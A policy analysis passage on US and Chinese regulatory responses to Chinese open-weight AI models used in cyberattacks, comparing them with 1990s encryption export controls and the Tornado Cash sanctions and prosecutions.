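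The order also affects government contractors. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that contractors with the relevant clause in their contracts must make a reasonable search for DeepSeek products, including any their subcontractors used. They must report any they find to the government within three business days. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and CISA decides whether to grant them.

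Private companies and individuals remain free to use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports. Several South Korean ministries had imposed a similar limit in February 2025, blocking DeepSeek on government computers because they were worried about data collection and leaks. In both countries, officials restricted their own use of DeepSeek for privacy reasons before the known ARTEX attacks.

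The American order also named no other Chinese developer. Reuters had reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wants to close that gap with his No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban federal systems from using AI models from any "foreign adversary" country. When the order came out, he called DeepSeek a tool for spying, stealing and getting round export controls (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). His statement did not mention the Korean breaches, although they had been in the news for two weeks.

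### The plan to make companies disclose Chinese models

On 18 November Reuters reported, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, that the Treasury and the White House's science office had discussed requiring private companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI models, according to three people. The plan would not forbid companies from using the models. It was unclear whether the plan had much support in the administration or would ever become a formal rule.

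The three people said the aim was to discourage reliance on Chinese models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Reuters called it a "name and shame" campaign. It closely resembles Dean Ball's July prediction that the government would make companies nervous about Chinese models instead of banning them. Reuters linked the plan to fears of dependence and to renewed pressure for a tougher line on China, partly over smuggled Nvidia chips. Its article does not mention the October attacks.

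Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, would have to make such a disclosure. It told Reuters that most of its AI activity runs on American models and it uses a few Chinese ones only through American providers. A rule requiring only a list of model names would not show whether a company uses Chinese models this way or sends customers' data to China. Companies would also have to know which models their suppliers had built on, which is often hard to find out once someone has adapted and renamed a model.

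### The House report and the Korean breaches

The committees' report of 20 November is the clearest case of American officials citing an attack carried out with a Chinese open-weight model as a reason for restrictions. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, wrote it after a joint investigation by their committees. The investigation began in April because more American companies were adopting cheap Chinese models and because of concern about distillation (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026).

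In their foreword, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairmen write that "South Korea offers an early warning." They attribute the breaches there to an attacker using a Chinese penetration-testing tool and a DeepSeek model. Just before this, in a passage on Zhipu's latest model, they cite Anthropic's tests and point out that anyone can remove the safeguards from public weights. That order makes the breaches seem like an example of what happens when developers give away powerful hacking tools, but the public evidence from Korea does not establish that the breaches depended on the model's weights being open.

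The chairmen spend more of the foreword on a comparison with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about them in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect the same to happen with Chinese AI, and think it would be harder to remove because a downloaded model can be built into many other products. This argument about dependence would be just as strong without the attacks on the Korean banks.

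Four of their measures depend on a model's Chinese origin, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*:

- Federal agencies would stop using Chinese-developed models, which extends the DeepSeek order to other developers.
- Contractors could not use them in federal work.
- Operators of critical infrastructure would remove them from sensitive functions.
- Nobody could spend federal cybersecurity grants on them.

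The measure on critical infrastructure goes furthest, because many operators are private companies. Similar measures on government purchases had been proposed in July, when Senator Cotton asked for a contractor ban and two think-tank analysts, quoted in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, recommended procurement rules as more workable than an outright ban.

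None of the four would have stopped the intruder in South Korea, since they restrict only what the victim runs. The chairmen's recommendations under the heading "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses" fit the Korean case better. Better defences would also help against an attacker using an American model. Other recommendations would penalise companies that distil American models, which might weaken or delay the next Chinese model.

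### Why the committees want more open models

Garbarino and Moolenaar put a recommendation to "Build the American Alternative" ahead of all these restrictions. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes it as a national open-weight initiative that would combine public computing power, shared evaluation facilities, and lawful access to American frontier models for training.

The committees had found that companies adopt Chinese models for practical reasons. Airbnb told them that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" compared with open-weight ones, which a company can adapt to its own data. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) relays their finding that American models can also cost up to 30 times as much per token when a company pays for hosted access. The report also cites data from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different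 models. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 percent of the tokens in the service's American requests.

The committees warn that OpenRouter's data may greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because they exclude models that companies run on their own machines. The data could also overstate Chinese models' share of the market, because they exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and because people who use a service for comparing models may care more than most about price.

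Uren considers the American initiative the best idea in the report, because companies will otherwise keep turning to China. But he calls the report's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy", because any model could have hidden faults. DoorDash, one of the companies the committees questioned, already treats its models' answers and proposed actions as untrusted.

The needs of cyber defenders are another reason to want American open models. In a July update on the investigation, the House Committee on Homeland Security wrote that companies and cyber defenders should not have to choose between restricted or expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Hugging Face had faced that choice after its break-in earlier that month. The committees had thus been considering the idea for months before the October attacks, so the attacks did not prompt it.

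The initiative is hard to reconcile with the chairmen's warning about Zhipu. If the danger is that anyone can remove the safeguards from public weights, an equally capable American model would be dangerous for the same reason. Lawful access to frontier models for training could make the problem worse by helping open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Shared testing might identify a dangerous American model before its release, but preventing the release would still require a developer willing to hold the model back or someone with the power to stop it.

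The developer of an American model would answer to American courts, the model would be less likely to carry Beijing's censorship, and no foreign government could cut off future versions. The chairmen apparently think these advantages outweigh the extra risk of misuse. Their position makes sense if attackers will have capable Chinese models anyway, because one more open model would then add little to what they can do. It would be harder to defend if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights and American models became the strongest available to attackers.

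### Responses by the end of November

Pressure from the committees had some effect without any new law. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, told them it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". Its new owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models and so had a commercial reason to make the change.

The Commerce Department announced a binding rule in November to keep Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely, for instance through data centres in other countries. The rule could slow the training of Chinese models, but it does not restrict publishing or downloading them. The department was responding to a gap in its chip controls, and Mint does not connect the rule with the hacking campaigns.

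Press coverage up to the end of November includes no prominent federal proposal to restrict all open-weight releases, or to impose rules on every frontier developer, because of the ARTEX attacks. A minor bill could have escaped notice, and Congress had had only a few weeks since CrowdStrike's report. But the harm was also easy to overlook. Few voters notice when spies read a foreign ministry's email, and ConnectWise's customers temporarily lost a backup service, but their stored backups remained intact as far as the company could tell.

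## China's draft export ban on cyber-capable models

On 16 October 2026, while American officials were debating who should be allowed to use Chinese models, China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls. The draft would ban the export of some AI hacking tools and require a licence to export the most advanced models. It could restrict open releases, because it would bind the developers who publish the weights. But it would also give open releases an automatic licence, so it would probably stop few of them.

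### What the draft covers

The draft would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of controlled exports that China has revised regularly since 2001. Twenty-three of them concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, count six prohibited AI technologies, which nobody may export, and 17 restricted ones, which require a licence.

The ban on hacking tools is narrow. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it covers AI technology that generates malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Tools that help people find vulnerabilities would need only a licence, since defenders use them too. Two other bans protect China's own secrets. One covers models trained on "core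 data", the most sensitive class of data under Chinese law, and the other high-performance agents for use in settings such as defence.

Advanced language models have a separate entry among the restricted technologies. A developer would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or other core technology if the model met any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.
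- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is at a "global leading level", which means a place in the world's top ten on some public measure.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model had met the first condition by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of the amount it requires. Four models, including Kimi K3, met the second. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the size and ranking conditions apply to models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data. But Akin, ChinaTalk, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal all treat training on important data as a separate ground for control.

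A model's size is a poor guide to its hacking ability. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, has no model above the limit of 2 trillion parameters, and any developer can design its next model to stay just below it. The ranking condition could cover a model like GLM-5.3, because a top-ten place in one specialised skill meets it. But a top-ten place for training efficiency or for the number of requests received worldwide also meets it, and neither has much to do with how dangerous a model is.

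The ranking condition also leaves officials a lot of discretion. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms in China and abroad, which often disagree, and does not specify whose ranking counts. Exporters must first judge whether their technology is on the list. Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020) explains that an exporter of restricted technology needs preliminary approval before negotiating and a final permit before any transfer. Provincial and central authorities are both involved in licensing, and the ministries have named no independent body to test a model's hacking capabilities.

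The proposal was open for public comment until 15 November, and Ding and Anderson still called it a draft in an article published that month. But one part is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including those the draft would ban. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue.

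### Whether publishing weights counts as an export

In its published answers about the draft, the Commerce Ministry says the central question is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Posting weights on a website that foreigners can use should therefore count as an export, even if nobody buys them or signs a contract.

The ministry does not say directly that an open-source release counts as an export, but its licensing plans imply it. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences and could proceed once registered. They would need no licence if they were not exports. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

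The same restricted model would face different rules depending on how it reached foreign users.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or another hosted service | Not controlled |
| As a lightweight version on a phone or computer | Not controlled, but the ministry has not defined "lightweight" |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | An export that can qualify for an automatic licence |
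| As weights delivered to a particular foreign customer | An export that needs a licence |
| As newly published weights | Apparently an export, with an automatic licence |
| As weights that were already public | Not controlled |

For most advanced models, the draft would require developers to notify the government before a release but would not let the government easily refuse. This is a weak restriction on release, but it could become a strong one if the ministry later attached conditions to the automatic licences or stopped granting them. The ministry has not published all the details of these licences, according to Akin. Advance notice would also give officials a chance to ask a developer privately to wait.

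The automatic licence is available only for restricted technologies, so the draft's effect on a model that is good at hacking depends on how officials classify it. If they counted a general-purpose model that can build exploits, such as GLM-5.3, as malicious-code technology, its developer could not lawfully publish the weights where foreigners could get them, and the draft would directly restrict open release. If they counted it only as an advanced language model or a tool for finding vulnerabilities, the developer could register it and publish. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think the classification may depend partly on whether a system is designed mainly for sensitive targets, a test that would favour the second reading. The published explanations do not settle which classification would apply.

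The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, including hacking tools. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to release their large models before the rule becomes final. For a while, the draft could make more advanced weights available to attackers.

Early registrations suggest that open releases can continue. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then open-sourced models and licensed them for use abroad. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) presents this as official approval. But the Chinese wording, repeated in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, is that the companies completed registration, which is not the same as obtaining a licence. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar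 IA* (2026) adds that the post did not identify the models or the destinations.

MiniMax confirmed that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. At least one developer therefore treated publishing weights as something it had to register. But nobody has reported the ministry refusing a release, so it is hard to know how much discretion it would use.

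### What developers changed

Some developers became more cautious in the weeks after the draft. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

The proposed ban gave Tencent and Moonshot a good reason to weaken their models. Removing offensive skills would make a model less likely to count as a prohibited hacking tool, and an automatic licence would not help a company whose model was classified that way. The timing is also consistent with a response to the draft. Companies can change a model's behaviour late in its development, although a few weeks is too short to plan and train a large model from scratch. The biggest companies also probably knew that controls were coming. A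 Chinese guide for exporters, Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*, mentions reports from July that regulators were discussing controls on frontier models, including their weights, with the main AI companies.

Tencent may also have had its own reasons. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would soon be capable enough in cybersecurity, and then in biology, to do real harm. By then CrowdStrike had named DeepSeek in its report on Vapor Panda, and no developer would want its own model named in a similar report. None of this shows how much the changes achieved. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, thinks that leaving offensive material out of training is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but that no existing method removes the risk entirely. Removing a model's trained refusals doesn't give it skills it never learned, although someone with the weights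 could try to teach it those skills.

Alibaba's decision is harder to attribute to the draft. The company could apparently have published the weights under an automatic licence, but keeping them private lets it charge everyone who wants the full model. It had also sold earlier flagships, such as Qwen3-Max in 2025, only as a hosted service. The draft may still have made open release less attractive. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. It would need a licence to publish any of them, but not to offer them as a hosted service.

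About two months before the draft ban, Z.ai took precautions with GLM-5.3 by carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about vulnerabilities. It left the model's hacking abilities largely in place, while later changes at Tencent and Moonshot did more to reduce such abilities.

### Why Beijing proposed it

According to the state-media post relayed in UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, the revision began in the first half of 2026, so the October breaches in South Korea did not start it. The breaches could have influenced the final wording, since two lawyers quoted in the post said that some of the AI entries had changed from a version a few months earlier. But the lawyers attributed the changes to developments in the industry and companies' objections, and the ministry did not mention South Korea, ARTEX or DeepSeek in its answers.

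Fear of misuse has the clearest official support. The ministry says that the malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, and that it could threaten national security and humanity if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained it. This is a plausible reason for the ban on hacking tools, but it explains the rest of the draft less well. The ministry promises to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, even though a hacking tool can still do damage after better ones appear. Controlling the old tool may achieve little if attackers would switch to the better ones, but that does not explain why a model's popularity or training efficiency should matter.

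The wish to control a strategic asset explains those conditions better. In recent years China has used the catalogue mostly for fields where it leads the world, such as rare earths and battery materials. In 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's. The new registration rule also covers the sale of Chinese technology companies to foreigners. ChinaTalk connects this with Manus, a Chinese AI startup that had moved to Singapore. Manus agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal.

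The Commerce Ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that it was "more than routine maintenance", because it targets industries in which China has a growing advantage. The inclusion of solar power supports his view, although the ministry gives a security reason for that too, citing the use of solar technology in space and defence.

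The automatic licence for open-sourcing fits poorly with this explanation, because a government that wanted to keep its best AI technology at home would probably not let companies release it to everyone. But publishing weights does not give away all of the technology, because companies usually keep their training data and training code private. The licensing system would also let Beijing restrict open releases later, when Chinese models are further ahead or relations with Washington are worse.

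Commercial advantage probably explains the draft's exemptions better than its controls. Open weights helped Chinese companies win users abroad, and hosted access brings in revenue, so the draft exempts both. The ministry says it consulted the main companies beforehand, and state media told them in a post to carry on business as usual. The draft makes open releases easy, which a government trying to push foreigners from free weights to paid services would not have done, although that aim would fit Alibaba's choice.

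There is little evidence that Beijing feared retaliation from governments whose companies had been attacked with Chinese models. The draft did appear while China and the United States were setting up a way to notify each other of AI incidents, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), and the ministry said it wanted to work with other countries on the risk of uncontrolled spread. However, a government worried about blame would have good reason to make Chinese companies monitor their own servers for attackers, and the draft does not cover hosted access. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, suggests that China was instead responding to Western countries' technology restrictions.

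On this evidence, China probably proposed the ban on hacking tools because it fears misuse, and the licensing of advanced models because it wants to control a strategic asset.

### What the country of origin can and cannot control

China can restrict future Chinese models more effectively than an importing country can, because it has jurisdiction over the developers before they publish. It has to supervise a few dozen companies at most, whereas an American ban on downloads would have to reach everyone with an internet connection, and anyone who broke it could pass the file on. A decision in Beijing also affects every country at once. India's government has restricted nothing, for instance, but Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models now face uncertainty about future releases, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*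 (Shivam, 2026).

Export controls on models work only if the country of origin wants them, and Beijing's priorities may differ from those of the countries its companies' models endanger. An importing country can act on its own through procurement rules or obligations on hosts in its territory, but neither applies to an attacker abroad.

A Chinese export control, like any other restriction imposed after release, cannot recall published weights or the versions that people abroad make from them. It also would not prevent a developer in another country from releasing an equally capable model.

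The draft would have changed little about the South Korean breaches even if it had already been in force. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is far below the 2-trillion-parameter limit, and if its ranking had brought it under control, DeepSeek could have used the automatic licence for open releases. The intruder probably used hosted access, which the draft does not control. ARTEX might have qualified as a prohibited hacking tool, depending on how officials applied the thresholds. But its author was Chinese, and the press described the suspect as based in China. If the intruder obtained ARTEX there, no export was needed.

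## Encryption exports and Tornado Cash: earlier attempts to restrict published code

Before China, the United States treated posting a file online as an export. It applied this rule to encryption software in the 1990s, and largely gave up after the software had spread abroad anyway. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, and a court later ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The September 11 attacks, which came between these two disputes, tested whether a catastrophe would lead Congress to restrict a technology that terrorists could download.

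### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments had the best methods largely to themselves until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. It lets two people who have never met write to each other in secret, because anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it.

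The American government classed encryption products as munitions, so their makers needed a State Department licence to export them. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) recounts that the department usually refused licences for keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all, and each extra bit doubles that number.

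The law never restricted the use or sale of encryption inside the United States, as the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act* report noted. But the export limit weakened domestic products too, because many companies could not afford to make two versions and sold the weak one to everybody.

The rules also treated the same code differently in print and on disk. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it. The department said he could export the book but not the disk.

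The Justice Department conducted a three-year criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP and gave it away in 1991. People had uploaded PGP only to American sites, but foreigners could download it from them, and officials regarded posting software on the internet as an export. The department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people around the world were using PGP, so a conviction might have deterred other programmers but could not have withdrawn the existing copies.

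### The Bernstein and Junger cases

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. When the State Department told him he needed a licence, he sued. He argued that source code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint. American courts almost never allow prior restraints, which require people to get the government's permission before speaking.

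In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed with him, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion without prompt review by a judge. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, so the ruling that did most to protect published code is not a binding precedent. The government relaxed its rules before the case was reheard, and the rehearing never took place.

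Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs on the website of his course on computers and the law. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that the code was more a working device than a form of expression. In April 2000 the appeals court in Cincinnati disagreed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it, and it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

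Together, the two cases give a publisher of code a good argument that the First Amendment applies. They don't establish that the publisher wins.

### Why the controls fell

The Clinton administration relaxed the controls in steps, which Kehl and colleagues describe.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 1996 | Commercial encryption moves from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient one |
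| September 1998 | Companies may export products with 56-bit keys without a licence |
| September 1999 | The White House announces an end to nearly all limits on retail products, whatever the key length |
| January 2000 | The new rules take effect and exempt publicly available source code |

At first the administration offered these concessions in exchange for key escrow, a system in which a third party stores a copy of every user's key so that the police can obtain it. Companies refused, and the administration eventually dropped the condition. But exports to sanctioned countries remained restricted, and *Encryption Export Controls* (Grimmett, 2001) notes that encryption made for military use stayed under State Department control.

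The court ruling for Bernstein, four months before the September 1999 announcement, must have added to the pressure. So did a bill to lift the controls, which 258 members of the House, a majority, had sponsored. But the spread of foreign encryption probably mattered more, because it undermined the purpose of the policy. A June 1999 study counted more than 500 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products, in nearly 70 countries, and found the products comparable in quality to American ones. Criminals abroad could get strong encryption from these companies, while American companies lost the sales. One institute estimated those losses at $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, a range so wide that the estimate can't have been much more than a guess.

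Kehl and colleagues wrote to oppose new FBI demands for access to encrypted phones, so they stress the controls' failures. But they acknowledge that the controls had some success in delaying the spread of strong encryption. Companies such as Microsoft and Lotus shipped versions with weak encryption abroad for years, which left foreign messages easier to read. In 2015 researchers found that many phones, browsers and websites still supported the weak keys left over from the 1990s controls, which exposed users to password theft.

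The controls therefore worked better on large companies than on determined individuals. A restriction on releasing model weights would probably have the same weakness, at least for models already published.

### Senator Gregg's proposal after September 11

Two days after the September 11 attacks, Senator Judd Gregg, a New Hampshire Republican, called for access to encrypted messages. Speaking on a spending bill, *H.R. 2500*, Gregg (2001) recalled that the former director of the FBI had called encryption the bureau's most significant problem. He said that manufacturers had refused to help, mostly for competitive reasons, but had an obligation as citizens to make the keys available under court supervision.

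Gregg returned to the subject on 19 September in *How to Address the Threat That Confronts Us Today* (2001), asking for "a new regime" in which the authorities could obtain keys through the courts. Because companies in many countries made encryption, he wanted to require anyone who sold it anywhere in the world to comply before they could sell anything in the United States. This might have worked on a large foreign manufacturer, but it would not have worked on someone who gave a program away and had no sales to lose.

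In the week after the attacks, The Register's *Americans want Uncryption* reported a poll in which 72 percent of respondents thought anti-encryption laws would be at least somewhat helpful against terrorism. In the same poll, 54 percent favoured reducing encryption even if that infringed on people's privacy and affected business.

Even so, no bill followed, and no other lawmaker publicly supported Gregg. HITBSecNews' *New encryption laws for e-mail unlikely* (2001), a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle story, reports that the Justice Department did not mention encryption when it asked Congress for new surveillance powers. Stewart Baker, a former chief lawyer of the National Security Agency, said that President Bush's officials had watched the Clinton administration struggle with the issue and would not repeat the attempt. Attorney General John Ashcroft had also opposed key escrow as a senator.

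The opponents were ready because they had won the same argument two years earlier. On 4 October the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2001) wrote to Gregg that terrorists would not use products with stored keys, and that everyone else's networks would become less secure. Representative Bob Goodlatte, who had sponsored the House bill to lift the export controls, pointed out that anyone could buy encryption from hundreds of foreign sources. By 17 October Gregg's spokesman had said there would be no bill, as CCIA (2001) announced with relief.

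This is limited evidence that even an enormous disaster need not lead to restrictions on published code, because the link between the disaster and the code was weak, with no evidence that the hijackers had encrypted their messages. If investigators traced an attack to a downloaded model, people defending the model's release would have a harder time.

Gregg was also unprepared. On 18 September, a day before his second speech, his office said he had no plans to introduce a bill. Zimmermann thought such a law would have had a better chance if it had been "on the table ready to go right after the attack". The surveillance powers the Justice Department did ask for became law within seven weeks, as part of the Patriot Act. This fits Kingdon's account. Opponents of Chinese open-weight models were much better prepared in 2026 than Gregg had been, since Hawley had introduced a bill and officials had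 drafted several other measures.

A narrower idea, making the misuse of encryption an offence, lasted longer. In 2003 a draft law known as Patriot II would have added a penalty for using encryption to commit a crime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Activists Alarmed by Measure Aimed at Blocking Encryption*. This idea also predated September 11, since the House bill to free encryption exports had contained a similar penalty in 1999. People who wanted strong encryption and people who feared it could both accept punishing its criminal use, although neither proposal became law.

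### The published-information rule

American export law now exempts most published material. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations do not cover information and software once they are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting a file on a public website is enough. Two of the rule's exceptions are relevant to model weights.

The older restriction covers published encryption software with long keys, which stays under export regulations until its source code is public and its publisher has met any duty to notify the government. Since 2021 that duty has applied only to non-standard cryptography, so the restriction now affects few people.

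The other exception is for computer files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make a gun's frame or receiver. In 2020 the department kept these files under export control, even when someone posts them online. They resemble model weights in that people publish them mainly for what a machine can do with them.

For now, the rule would protect most open-weight releases made from the United States. The short-lived 2025 rule on exporting weights also exempted published weights. Weights that a developer gives only to approved applicants would not qualify, and weights under a licence that limits who may pass them on might not either. The protection covers only export law, so Congress could still forbid publication directly, and a state could try to do the same.

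The Commerce Department could also easily withdraw this protection, because it rests on a regulation the department wrote. The department has already made an exception for published gun files without a new statute. After a disaster, a similar exception for models above some level of hacking or biological ability would be one of the quickest restrictions available to an American administration, and opponents would have to rely on the First Amendment to stop it.

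### Would the First Amendment protect weights?

No court appears to have decided whether publishing model weights is protected speech. One argument for protection is that researchers study, compare and modify weights, and publishing them lets other people check a developer's claims, much as publishing source code did for Bernstein. The Supreme Court also said in 2011, in a case about pharmacies' prescription records, that creating and distributing information is speech, and weights are information. A licensing system for weights would also resemble the one that the judges in Bernstein's case disliked, because officials would decide before publication who may speak.

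However, programmers write source code partly for each other to read, whereas a training process produces weights, which are billions of numbers that mean nothing to a person until a computer runs them. The judges in Bernstein's case ruled only on source code and expressly left open whether the same protection covers object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. Weights are further from human language than object code is.

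Even if weights count as speech, the government could restrict them for what they do. Courts generally allow such a restriction if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and limits no more speech than necessary. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York applied this test to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order barring the hacker magazine *2600* from posting it. The program remained easy to find on other websites.

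The government would also have to show that its restriction reduces the harm. An order to take down a model that thousands of people already have would be hard to justify, because attackers could keep using their copies. A rule against publishing a more dangerous successor would be easier to defend, especially if it rested on test results and allowed a quick appeal to a judge. A general requirement to get a licence for all weights would be the most vulnerable to a legal challenge.

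Foreign companies operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so DeepSeek could not invoke them from China, but Americans who want to download its models have a claim of their own. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. One of the publications in that case was the *Peking Review*. Someone who wanted Chinese weights could cite that decision if a court first accepted that weights are speech.

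### Tornado Cash and the limits of sanctions

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a tool that breaks the visible link between the sender and the recipient of cryptocurrency. Anyone can normally trace payments on Ethereum, the network it runs on, because the ledger is public. A user deposits a fixed amount into a pool with many other people's deposits and later withdraws the same amount to a new address. To withdraw, the user submits a mathematical proof of having made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on the network, do this without an operator. In 2020 the developers gave up the ability to change or delete the main contracts, which made them immutable.

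In March 2022 the Lazarus Group, a hacking group that works for the North Korean state, stole more than $600 million in cryptocurrency from the Ronin network, which served an online game. The Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash that August, saying that criminals had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by Lazarus. The $7 billion seems to have been close to the total that passed through the mixer, which included lawful users' money.

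The Treasury imposed sanctions on mixers for what they did for North Korea, regardless of whether anyone controlled them. Three months before it sanctioned the open tool, Tornado Cash, it sanctioned Blender.io over the same theft, and Blender.io had operators who held their customers' money.

GitHub responded to the sanctions at once by removing the project's code and suspending its developers' accounts, and use of the mixer fell sharply. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, put a copy of the code back online for teaching and research. The Treasury then clarified that Americans could copy, publish and discuss the code, as long as they did not make prohibited transactions with it. The contracts kept working throughout, and in March 2024 the analysis company Elliptic reported that Lazarus was using them again.

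Six Tornado Cash users, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, sued the Treasury. They lost in the trial court but won in November 2024 before the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The emergency powers the Treasury had used let it block foreigners' property, but the judges held that the immutable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them, control them or keep others from using them. The judges acknowledged the danger from North Korea but said updating the law was up to Congress.

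The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025, and in April the trial court barred it from enforcing the sanctions again. By March 2026, the department had told Congress that people can use mixers legitimately for financial privacy, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*.

Despite the ruling, the Treasury could still block dealings with a company like DeepSeek, which is foreign and has property, customers and employees. The ruling would do more to protect copies of its models that other people already hold. Once thousands of people have the weights under a licence that lets them do almost anything, it is hard to argue that those copies are still DeepSeek's property. But the court was interpreting one statute, and Congress could write another that covers things nobody owns.

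### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Prosecutors could not stop the contracts, so they pursued the people who had made them. In 2023 they charged Roman Storm, one of the founders, with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that the government accused him of knowingly helping criminals hide more than $1 billion. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted him on the licensing charge but could not agree on the other two. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on those two charges in October.

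Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him of all three charges, but she did not rule at a hearing in April, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. His lawyers argue that he maintained a lawful tool that criminals also used, and that convicting him would make publishing software a crime. Prosecutors reply that he helped money launderers and profited from them. The First Amendment barely came up at the hearing, which suggests that the outcome may depend on how he ran the business around the code.

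That distinction matters a great deal for a developer of open weights. Storm and his colleagues maintained a website through which people used the mixer, and kept doing so after the thefts became known. A developer who publishes weights and has no further dealings with users is in a safer position than one who also hosts the model and keeps serving customers he knows are criminals.

A Dutch court was harsher on Storm's colleague Alexey Pertsev, sentencing him in May 2024 to five years and four months for money laundering. He had argued that nobody could control the contracts, and the judges answered that he and his partners had designed them that way. The same reasoning would count against any AI developer who published weights despite a clear warning about what attackers would do with them.

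### How far the comparison with model weights holds

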